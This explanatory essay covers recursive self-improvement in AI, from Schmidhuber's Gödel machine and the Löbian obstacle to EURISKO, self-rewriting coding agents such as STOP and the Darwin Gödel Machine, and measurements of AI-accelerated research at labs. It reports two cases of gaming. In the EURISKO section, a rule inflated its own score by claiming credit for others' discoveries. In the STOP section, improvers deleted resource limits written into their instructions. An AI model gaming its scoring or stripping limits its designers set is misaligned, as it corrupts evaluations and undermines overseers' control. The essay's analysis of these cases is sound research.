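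Davidson and Houlden also assumed the Cobb-Douglas case, yet their median for *r* stayed above one. Their result differs from Ho and Whitfill's partly because Davidson and Houlden adjusted *r* upward to account for smarter AI, and there is very little data to support that adjustment. A smarter researcher might need fewer experiments to reach the same result, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

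Ho and Whitfill suggested that AI companies could directly measure how much software progress depends on computing power by giving randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They also proposed testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This second test would require a frontier training run, which only a few organisations can afford.

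## The Gödel machine: self-rewriting that must be proved useful

A program that installs its own improvements needs a way to tell an improvement from a mistake. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a strict test in which the program may change any part of its code, including the part that looks for changes, but only after proving that the change is useful. This is recursion in Yudkowsky's sense, defined precisely enough to prove theorems about. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

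### What the machine starts with

The machine is a computer with a lifetime of *T* time steps, during which it receives inputs and rewards and produces outputs. Its initial program has two parts that run side by side. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to the program.

The programmers also supply a utility function, which defines the goal. In the standard version, utility at time *t* is the expected total reward from then until the end of the machine's life:

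*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)].

Every step spent searching for proofs comes out of the same lifetime, so the formula counts the cost of thinking.

The proof searcher works from a list of axioms, which describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
- the environment, perhaps only as a set of possible probability distributions over inputs;
- the rewards, the costs of actions and the utility function;
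- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability;
- the machine's own initial code.

The last item is possible even though the axioms are part of the code they describe. Schmidhuber pointed out that a program can contain instructions for printing its own full text, and so can contain a complete description of itself.

### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. They can add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines. They can also record the current contents of part of the memory as a fact, which lets the machine use what it has observed. No instruction can add a line that doesn't follow, so the machine never has to check a finished proof.

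A proof technique can also put forward a candidate program to replace the present one. The machine switches to it only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber called a target theorem. This compares two futures from a moment *t*<sub>1</sub> slightly ahead, which leaves time to make the switch:

*u*(switch at *t*<sub>1</sub>) > *u*(keep running the present program at *t*<sub>1</sub>).

The present program would go on searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of every rewrite it would find later. Suppose rewrite A is worth 10 units of reward, and the proof searcher would find rewrite B, worth 50, an hour later. If A deletes the searcher, the machine would lose B by switching, so it can't prove that switching is better (assuming its axioms are true). If A keeps the searcher and B would still work afterwards, the machine may be able to prove that switching is better.

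Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem, switching now has higher expected utility than waiting for any alternative. He called such a switch globally optimal.

The switch to a new program is optimal only relative to the machine's current utility function, axioms, hardware and proof searcher. If that searcher would never find a better program B, the machine can switch to A and the switch still counts as globally optimal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible program.

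Utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so it includes the effect of one change on how the machine makes all later changes. Schmidhuber therefore saw no need for a separate system to improve the improver, another to improve that one, and so on. The proof requirement also protects the machine's goal, because the machine may rewrite its utility function only if it proves that the rewrite is better according to the old one.

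### One rewrite that passes and one that fails

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine can earn the most by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose the machine runs for 1,000 steps and each press earns one unit, the most it can earn in a step. The candidate program only presses the lever, and *t*<sub>1</sub> is step 100.

If the machine switches, it earns 900 units in the remaining 900 steps. If it doesn't, it earns nothing in step 101, because it is still setting up, and at most 899 units after that. Since 900 is greater than 899, the rewrite passes without the machine having to work out what else it might have found. The rewrite also deletes the proof searcher, so the machine will make no further improvements.

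Now suppose another machine earns one unit a step from lever A. It has tried lever B a hundred times and received two units every time. The candidate program would press B from now on. The machine's axioms state only that each press of B yields either nothing or two units. The machine can use the hundred results, but nothing in the axioms connects them with the next press. B might never yield anything again, so the machine cannot prove that switching is better, even though most people would switch.

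The programmers could add an axiom that B pays with some fixed probability, and that every value of this probability was equally likely at the start. After a hundred payments in a hundred tries, the expected probability is 101/102. The machine can then prove that a press of B is worth about 1.98 units on average, almost twice as much as a press of A. The evidence is the same as before, but the added assumption lets the machine learn from it. If that assumption is wrong, B may be worth less than A despite the proof.

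### The price of proof

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Schmidhuber accepted that a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and that in some environments it would never prove a target theorem. He replied that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. Engineers, however, regularly adopt changes they have tested but can't prove useful, as most people would with lever B.

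Even when a proof exists, finding it can take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time that shrinks with the technique's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique of ten instructions gets about one ten-billionth of the time. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, a computer that runs a billion steps a second will find the proof in about three hours. A technique of twenty instructions that also needs 1,000 steps would take about three million years.

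Schmidhuber proved that this method is optimal in the sense that it is slower than the best proof technique only by a constant factor, but in the second case the constant is 10<sup>20</sup>. He hoped that the machine would find ways to speed up its own searcher, though it must find the first speed-up with the slow searcher. He also suggested giving it useful theorems as extra axioms so that it wouldn't have to prove them from scratch.

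Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, objected that assuming such a searcher almost feels like cheating, because building a Gödel machine must then be as hard as building general AI. A searcher that eventually finds a proof is easy to write, but the objection is convincing for a searcher that must find useful proofs in time, because the design leaves most of the difficulty of invention to it.

### Trusting a successor

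The lever-pressing program never proves anything, but most useful rewrites would keep a proof searcher. Keeping one creates a difficulty that more computing power does not remove.

Suppose the machine is evaluating a faster successor that uses the same axioms and rules of inference, together called *T*. The successor will act on whatever it proves in *T*. To show that those actions will be good, the present machine must prove in *T* that if *T* proves an action good, then it is good. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system therefore cannot establish its own reliability about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

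The argument assumes that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", and goes as follows:

1. Using Gödel's method of self-reference, write a sentence C that means "if *T* proves C, then φ".
2. Suppose *T* proves C. Since *T* can verify its own proofs, it also proves that it proves C.
3. Combining these two results, *T* proves φ.
4. So if *T* proves C, it proves φ, and by the assumption φ is then true. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves C, then φ", which is C.
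5. Since *T* proves C, it proves φ by steps 2 and 3.

If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to *T* proving its own consistency, and the argument shows that *T* then proves 0 = 1. A system is therefore inconsistent if, for every sentence φ, it proves that φ is true if φ is provable in the system.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequences for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called the problem the Löbian obstacle. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares showed that it applies to Gödel machines, which cannot prove that a successor using the same system will be consistent.

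They also found a problem with evaluating the option of not switching. A machine that doesn't switch will go on using *T*, which it cannot prove consistent. If *T* is inconsistent, it can prove anything, so the machine might, by luck, later adopt the best possible policy. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that a given switch is better than not switching.

The lever-pressing rewrite escapes this problem because even a lucky machine could not earn more reward. Another of Schmidhuber's examples, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, seems not to escape it. He thought it might be easy to prove that this change was worth the brief time needed to install it. But a faster searcher is useful only if acting on its proofs does good, which the machine cannot prove.

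Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it applies to switches that the machine has already proved useful and assumes that the axioms are consistent. The obstacle suggests that there may be very few such switches. To be globally optimal, a switch has to take every later rewrite into account, which also makes it so hard to prove useful.

### Proposed remedies

Adding self-trust as an axiom doesn't work. Fallenstein and Soares illustrated this with an agent whose goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, it will either press the button at the next step or have proved by then that the button will get pressed later, so waiting seems safe. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never presses the button. They called this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory, without the extra axiom, cannot justify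 waiting and so presses the button.

Another remedy uses a series of systems. *T*<sub>0</sub> is standard set theory, *T*<sub>1</sub> adds the axiom that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, *T*<sub>2</sub> adds the same axiom about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A machine using *T*<sub>7</sub> can justify switching to a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, but after seven rewrites it reaches *T*<sub>0</sub> and can justify no more in this way. Fallenstein also found an infinite series that lets rewrites continue indefinitely. Each system in it proves that the next system's results are true, but only for statements that a computer could check case by case, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*" for every *t*.

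*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, which would remove some of the freedom that defines a Gödel machine. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle, and offers two logics that avoid it.

Other researchers have replaced certainty with probability. An early system by Christiano and colleagues suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers arguments that later evidence can overturn, and finds it plausible that a system using them could trust itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.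 They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next. None of this work yet gives a Gödel machine a general way to prove that its successors are safe to trust.

Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they still expected self-improving AI to use logic whenever it needed high confidence in some property of its successor's code. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AI's recent success came from a shift away from logic towards statistical learning. A system that does not require proof can avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it loses the guarantee that proof provides.

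### Attempts to build one

No one is known to have built a complete Gödel machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, turned to the question of how to do so, and Bas Steunebrink described the work two years later in an interview, MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). (MIRI is Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

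Steunebrink had written Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change itself. It divides a program's work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gives a program on an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. A process can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the underlying system.

He considered that part of the problem solved. He was still working on a description of the system that the program could use in proofs about itself, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle reasoning about running code that included the provers themselves. He was not optimistic that anyone could start such a program and wait for it to improve itself, so he was also working on systems that people would teach and correct as they grew.

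Steunebrink could thus build the part that gives the machine access to its code. Hanson had warned that such access is not enough, and the Gödel machine is an exact example. It can read and rewrite all of its software, but its search might never prove a single change useful. In that case, its multiplication factor would be zero. Programs that do rewrite themselves have mostly tested their changes instead of proving them useful.

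## Programs that rewrite themselves by trial, from EURISKO to coding agents

A program that tests its changes can try a new version and keep it if it does well, without having to prove that it is better. This lets it accept improvements that a Gödel machine would have to ignore, but it can also keep the wrong changes, because a test may measure the wrong thing or a good result may be luck.

### EURISKO

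The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began EURISKO in 1976 and continued it at Stanford University. The program consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some dealt with a particular subject, such as designing circuits for computer chips. Others suggested new rules or altered old ones, and could work on any rule, including themselves. For example, EURISKO started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat said most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write rules that could usually be altered without breaking.

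EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In the tournament version, each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. EURISKO tested designs in simulated battles and won the American championship in 1981, having never played a human before. It won again the next year, after the organisers changed the rules.

Lenat chose the subjects and helped with the search. He went through the results after about every twelve hours of machine time, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. In a 1983 paper, he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, adding that neither could have won alone.

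EURISKO gave each rule a numerical worth, which rose when the rule helped to discover something valuable. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it simply added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good.

EURISKO could change even the rules it used to change other rules, but its improvements led to fewer and fewer further improvements, and eventually Lenat couldn't get it to improve any more.

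### Insight or knowledge?

Yudkowsky concluded that giving a program access to its own rules is not enough. EURISKO made its changes either blindly or by following simple procedures, so it searched slowly. He thought it lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its multiplication factor, *k*, therefore stayed below one.

Lenat blamed a lack of ordinary knowledge. Supplying EURISKO with facts about each new subject had been laborious, so he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He hoped eventually to connect EURISKO to it. Yudkowsky said that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not explained what was wrong with Lenat's theory, which Hanson found quite plausible. Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier posts, one of which compared entering facts by hand to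 building a calculator by typing in the answer to every sum.

A loop like EURISKO's should get much further with enough facts if Lenat was right, but more facts would help little without a better way of choosing what to try if Yudkowsky was. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, later let researchers run such a loop with far more knowledge. But they are also much better than EURISKO's rules at proposing sensible changes, so we can't tell from their success which man was right.

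### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to propose the changes. They began with an "improver", a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each version by how well it improved solutions to a test problem.

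The test problem used strings of ten ones and zeros. A hidden rule labeled each string by whether certain positions contained an odd number of ones. Some of the labels were wrong, and the solution had to predict the labels of new strings. Across five runs, average performance on fresh examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 produced established search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate the best solutions found so far.

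Zelikman and colleagues also compared the original improver with one from the fourth round on five other problems. Both started from the same solutions.

| Problem | Score with the original improver | Score with the improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying logical formulas | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| The label problem without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
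| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure made the improver worse. The loop therefore produced gains only when the language model, the one part it could not change, was good enough. Zelikman and colleagues said their system was not full recursive self-improvement, because the model stayed the same. They also noted that an improver that is better at the test problem is not necessarily better at improving itself.

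The scoring needed protection here too. In an early version, the improver's instructions to GPT-4 included limits on its use of computing resources, and later improvers deleted those limits.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary software, called a scaffold, that gives it instructions and tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such agents rewrite their own scaffolds. The starting agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files.

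The system made 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel, as follows:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. OpenAI's model o1 read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent edited a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent took a coding test.
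5. If it ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The language model and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed. The tests were SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Each agent first tried ten tasks, and only the better ones went on to more, to save money.

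The best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% at the start. On the full Polyglot test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit files by replacing particular passages, to make several attempts at a task and pick the best, and to take account of earlier attempts. The score fell twice along the best agent's line of descent, so a system that discarded every version that scored lower than its predecessor would have missed it.

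Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. These scores come from subsets of each benchmark, so the Polyglot figures differ from those above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

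The third row matters most for recursion because the starting agent remained the improver throughout. That agent still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so most of the gain didn't require recursion. Letting the improvers improve added the other 11 and 10 points. But a full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for the version with a fixed improver, so some of those extra points may have come from the extra spending.

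Another result bears more directly on skill at self-modification. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. Later agents seem to have been less likely to produce new agents that had lost this ability, although they also started from better code.

Zhang and colleagues tested the final scaffolds with other language models. The SWE-bench scaffold, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 19.0% for the starting scaffold. The Polyglot scaffold, which had evolved with o3-mini, helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet much less, raising its score from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues took both results as signs of general improvement, but the Polyglot result only weakly supports this.

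### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, ran a simpler loop in which the best agent so far made each change. The agent could edit all of its own Python code but not the language models it used. Agents were ranked half on test scores, a quarter on cost and a quarter on speed.

The run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose unevenly from 17% to a high of 53%, with 47% in round 9 and 27% in round 13 before the high in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score near 50% by seven points in either direction.

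Robeyns and colleagues acknowledged that much of the early gain came from making the agent faster and cheaper. The test cut agents off after five minutes, so an agent that edited files faster could finish more tasks without being any better at solving them.

The loop achieved little on hard mathematics and science questions. One of the agent's models, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the starting agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspected that some of the reasoning aids the agent added interrupted the model's own reasoning. They also struggled to get the agent to propose original changes. Its early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first idea often led to a series of poor variations.

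SWE-bench Verified has itself proved unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

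Memorized answers alone cannot explain these agents' gains, since each agent kept the same language models throughout. But a better scaffold might help a model use what it remembers. The range of tasks was also narrow. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the 50 tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's second round of testing came from two software projects, Django and Sphinx.

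### Good coders and good ancestors

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at coding will be better at improving itself, because improving itself is a coding task. This sounds reasonable, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants become. The measures that the two earlier systems used to choose parents had correlations of only about 0.27 to 0.44 with the later success of an agent's line. (A correlation of one would be a perfect match, and zero would be no relationship.)

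Their system, first released in 2025, scores an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The score is the total number of tests that members of the clade have passed, divided by the total number they have taken.

Suppose agent A passes five of ten tasks and its offspring pass four of twenty, while agent B passes three of ten and its offspring pass twelve of twenty. A has the higher score on its own, 50% against 30%, but B has the higher score by clade, which counts an agent together with its offspring: 15 out of 30 (50%) against 9 out of 30 (30%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore be more likely to build on B. Its clade-based estimate correlated with later success at 0.63 to 0.78.

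The system also decides separately whether to make a new agent or to test an existing one further, so it can stop testing an agent that fails its first few tasks. Its best agent solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 53.33% and 50% for its two predecessors, and it needed less than half as much computing time. If the test had 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the agents solved 34, 32 and 30 of them, so the saving in computing time is more impressive than the difference in scores.

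Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also proved that their system could make the same decisions as his original Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good each clade would become. The proof assumes that finding proofs takes no resources, that tests are repeatable, that each change uses one unit of the budget, and that only the final agent matters. In practice, the system can only estimate each clade's value from the descendants produced so far.

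Their finding makes rising test scores harder to interpret. A system's agents can keep getting better at coding without getting better at producing successors, and the best agents can descend from a mediocre coder.

### Successors in 2026

*Hyperagents* (2026) tries to remove this dependence on coding skill by extending the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding and making the procedure that generates new agents editable too. An agent can therefore improve how it makes changes as well as how it does its task.

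Although this system had more freedom to change itself, most of its changes were not good. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) examined its 40-generation coding runs, in which an agent had to solve at least four of ten preliminary tasks to get a full test. In the median run, only two generations (5%) did so. When the researchers added a component that learned to predict the effects of changes, the figure rose to 45%. The component helped the system choose better changes, which Yudkowsky thought EURISKO could not do well enough.

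Other systems give the agent better evidence about what to change. The Darwin Gödel Machine based each change on a single agent's failure at a single task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how several agents tackled the same task to identify which traits made the difference. This produced reusable changes to the way an agent works, which supported strong coding performance. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Group-Evolving Agents picks two parents at a time and lets each learn from a shared record of what both have tried.

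An agent can also change while it works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls Live-SWE-agent the first software agent to do this continuously, mainly by making new tools for itself during a task. This avoids a long and expensive search beforehand.

As agents get close to a perfect score on a benchmark, their scores have little room to rise, so it is harder to tell whether the next round of self-improvement is larger or smaller than the last.

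### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs other than its own scaffold. One of those programs helped train the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on, so its work could affect its own underlying models, a part of the system that the coding agents could not change.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the task, a starting program and an automatic way to score the results. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, language models then propose changes to the code, and the system runs and scores the new versions. It stores the best correct ones in a database, from which it draws the next starting points. The setup may take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding hidden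 constraints and adjusting the goals before it produced valid solutions.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel is a small routine that runs directly on the chips, and this one multiplies large matrices.

A routine that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23 of its former time, or about 81%, a saving of 19%. If that saved 1% of total training time, the routine must have accounted for about 5% of it. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the routine's running time to zero, training would have taken only about 5% less time.

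A 1% saving lets the same chips do about 1% more training. If software efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimated, that gain equals about four days of ordinary progress.

Suppose, generously, that 1% more training makes AlphaEvolve 1% better at finding the next saving. As with Yudkowsky's compiler, the gains then form a series in which each is a hundredth of the last:

1% + 0.01% + 0.0001% + … ≈ 1.01%.

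The loop has a *k* of about 0.01, so nearly all of the benefit comes in the first round. If AlphaEvolve found twenty separate savings of 1% for each new generation of models, training would take 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, of the time it used to. The same chips could then do 22% more training, and *k* would be about 0.2, roughly the same as for the compiler.

Robeyns and colleagues rightly cite AlphaEvolve as a proof of principle for improving a model and its agent together, but its 1% gain is in training speed. A model that finishes training slightly sooner is no more capable unless the developers use the time saved to train it further. The estimate also covers only this kernel, not AI's other contributions to research inside a laboratory.

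### How recursive is a loop around a frozen model?

On Yudkowsky's five-level scale, the frozen language model makes up most of the cognitive level. The scaffold mainly contains tools and knowledge of how to approach a programming problem. An agent that rewrites its scaffold is therefore rather like Engelbart's team, who built better tools without changing their own brains.

The comparison isn't exact, because the scaffold also controls how the agent uses its model. It can make the model try a problem five times or check its own work, and people can't direct their own thinking so freely. The agent then uses the new scaffold to make the next change. This is recursion in Yudkowsky's sense, since the improver itself improves, but only part of the improver can change.

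The frozen model seems to limit how much changes to the scaffold can achieve. Self-improvement failed with GPT-3.5 and did little for o3-mini on reasoning tests where it already did well. The benefit of a better model also depended on the scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7, the starting scaffold's SWE-bench score fell by one point, while the evolved scaffold's rose by 9.5. An agent that could improve both model and scaffold might therefore gain more than these experiments suggest. Zhang and colleagues proposed letting agents rewrite their own training programs next, but had not tried it because training a model takes so much computing power.

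### Testing whether the improver gets better

A fixed improver can keep raising a score for a while, just as a carpenter of constant skill can keep improving a house. So to show that self-improvement ability is growing, researchers have to separate the improver from the thing it improves.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a swap test to check whether an improver has become better at improving agents. Researchers give an early improver and a later one from the same run the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the resulting successors on tasks that weren't used to choose any of the changes. The improver has become better if the later version reliably produces better successors.

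The Darwin Gödel Machine's run with a fixed improver is useful evidence, but it is not this test, because later improvers in the full system worked on agents that were already better, and the full system and the fixed-improver version cost different amounts. The Self-Taught Optimizer came closer, since both of its improvers started from the same solutions to the five other problems. The later improver was better at improving those solutions, but the results don't show that it was better at improving improvers.

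Repeated runs also matter, because picking the best of many agents rewards luck. Suppose 80 agents each try 60 tasks, and every agent has a 40% chance of solving any given task. The top scorer would solve about 55% on average, even though all the agents are equally good. On a second test with new tasks, that agent would average about 40%.

Chen and colleagues searched for studies of self-improving AI and found 90 that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% of these checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole loop. Of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, four compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points on equal budgets.

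Researchers would need a series of swap tests, not just one successful test, to show that improvement feeds on itself strongly enough to accelerate. Suppose improvers from rounds 0, 20 and 40 each raise the same agent's score from 20% to 30%, at costs of $1,000, $900 and $600. The improvers are getting better by a growing amount. If the costs were $1,000, $900 and $890, they would still be getting better, but by a shrinking amount.

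The work needed for the next real improvement matters too, because the agent doesn't stay at 20%. If going from 30% to 40% is twice as hard as going from 20% to 30%, an improver that needs only 10% less work for a given improvement will still slow down. The returns parameter *r* describes this balance between better researchers and harder problems for whole fields, and a series of swap tests could measure it inside a single program.

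## How strong the loop is in AI research

An AI company could run a swap test on its own research. Two equally skilled teams would get the same starting model, the same chips and six months, but one would use last year's best AI and the other this year's. The difference between their results would show how much the year's improvement in AI adds to research. To tell whether the loop is subcritical, the company would also need to know how much harder the next gain has become. If the difficulty has grown by more than the AI's contribution, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

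*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses this comparison to define "recursive gain". A system has recursive gain if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. The paper counts self-improvement as recursive only if such gains continue from each successor to the next.

AI companies mostly publish other numbers, and the best known is the share of code that AI writes. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that, by Anthropic's count, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company published in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025.

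That share is a poor guide to the strength of the loop. Compilers already write nearly all the machine code that computers run, and nobody takes this as a sign of an imminent intelligence explosion. Coding is also only part of research. If a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 5 hours instead of 50. The whole project then takes 55 hours, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still go only twice as fast.

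The amount of code is slightly more informative. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. If Claude writes longer or less useful code than people do, the true increase in output is smaller.

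### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The estimate doesn't measure how valuable the work was, and Claude might be leading projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

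OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration", also in September, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Researchers evidently find the agents useful, but spending is an input to research, and researchers may use agents for tasks of little value when their employer pays.

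Companies also ask employees how much more productive AI makes them. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four times with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn, users of the company's most capable internal model put it at about twelve times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These are informal estimates from polls and interviews, and there is nothing to check them against.

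METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, because of how the questions were asked, and because people have difficulty judging their own speed-up. Randomized trials would be better, but they have become difficult to run. Early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers in METR's first trial. In a progress report, METR (2026) found that newer models sped developers up, but some developers refused to take part or kept certain work out of the study. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its data indicated.

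### Agents working alone

Two tests outside the companies examined what AI can do with little human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. The agents seem to have failed at the research rather than the coding, though two cases can't establish a rate of progress.

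The other test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had together made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated that each 1% of speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 to spend, but they added little further speed-up.

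*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches, but a second robot of the same height then has little left to do. The first day's harvest is therefore a poor guide to the month's. A taller robot would help, so the crucial question is how much higher each new generation of AI can reach.

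### An outside look at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

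METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

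The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

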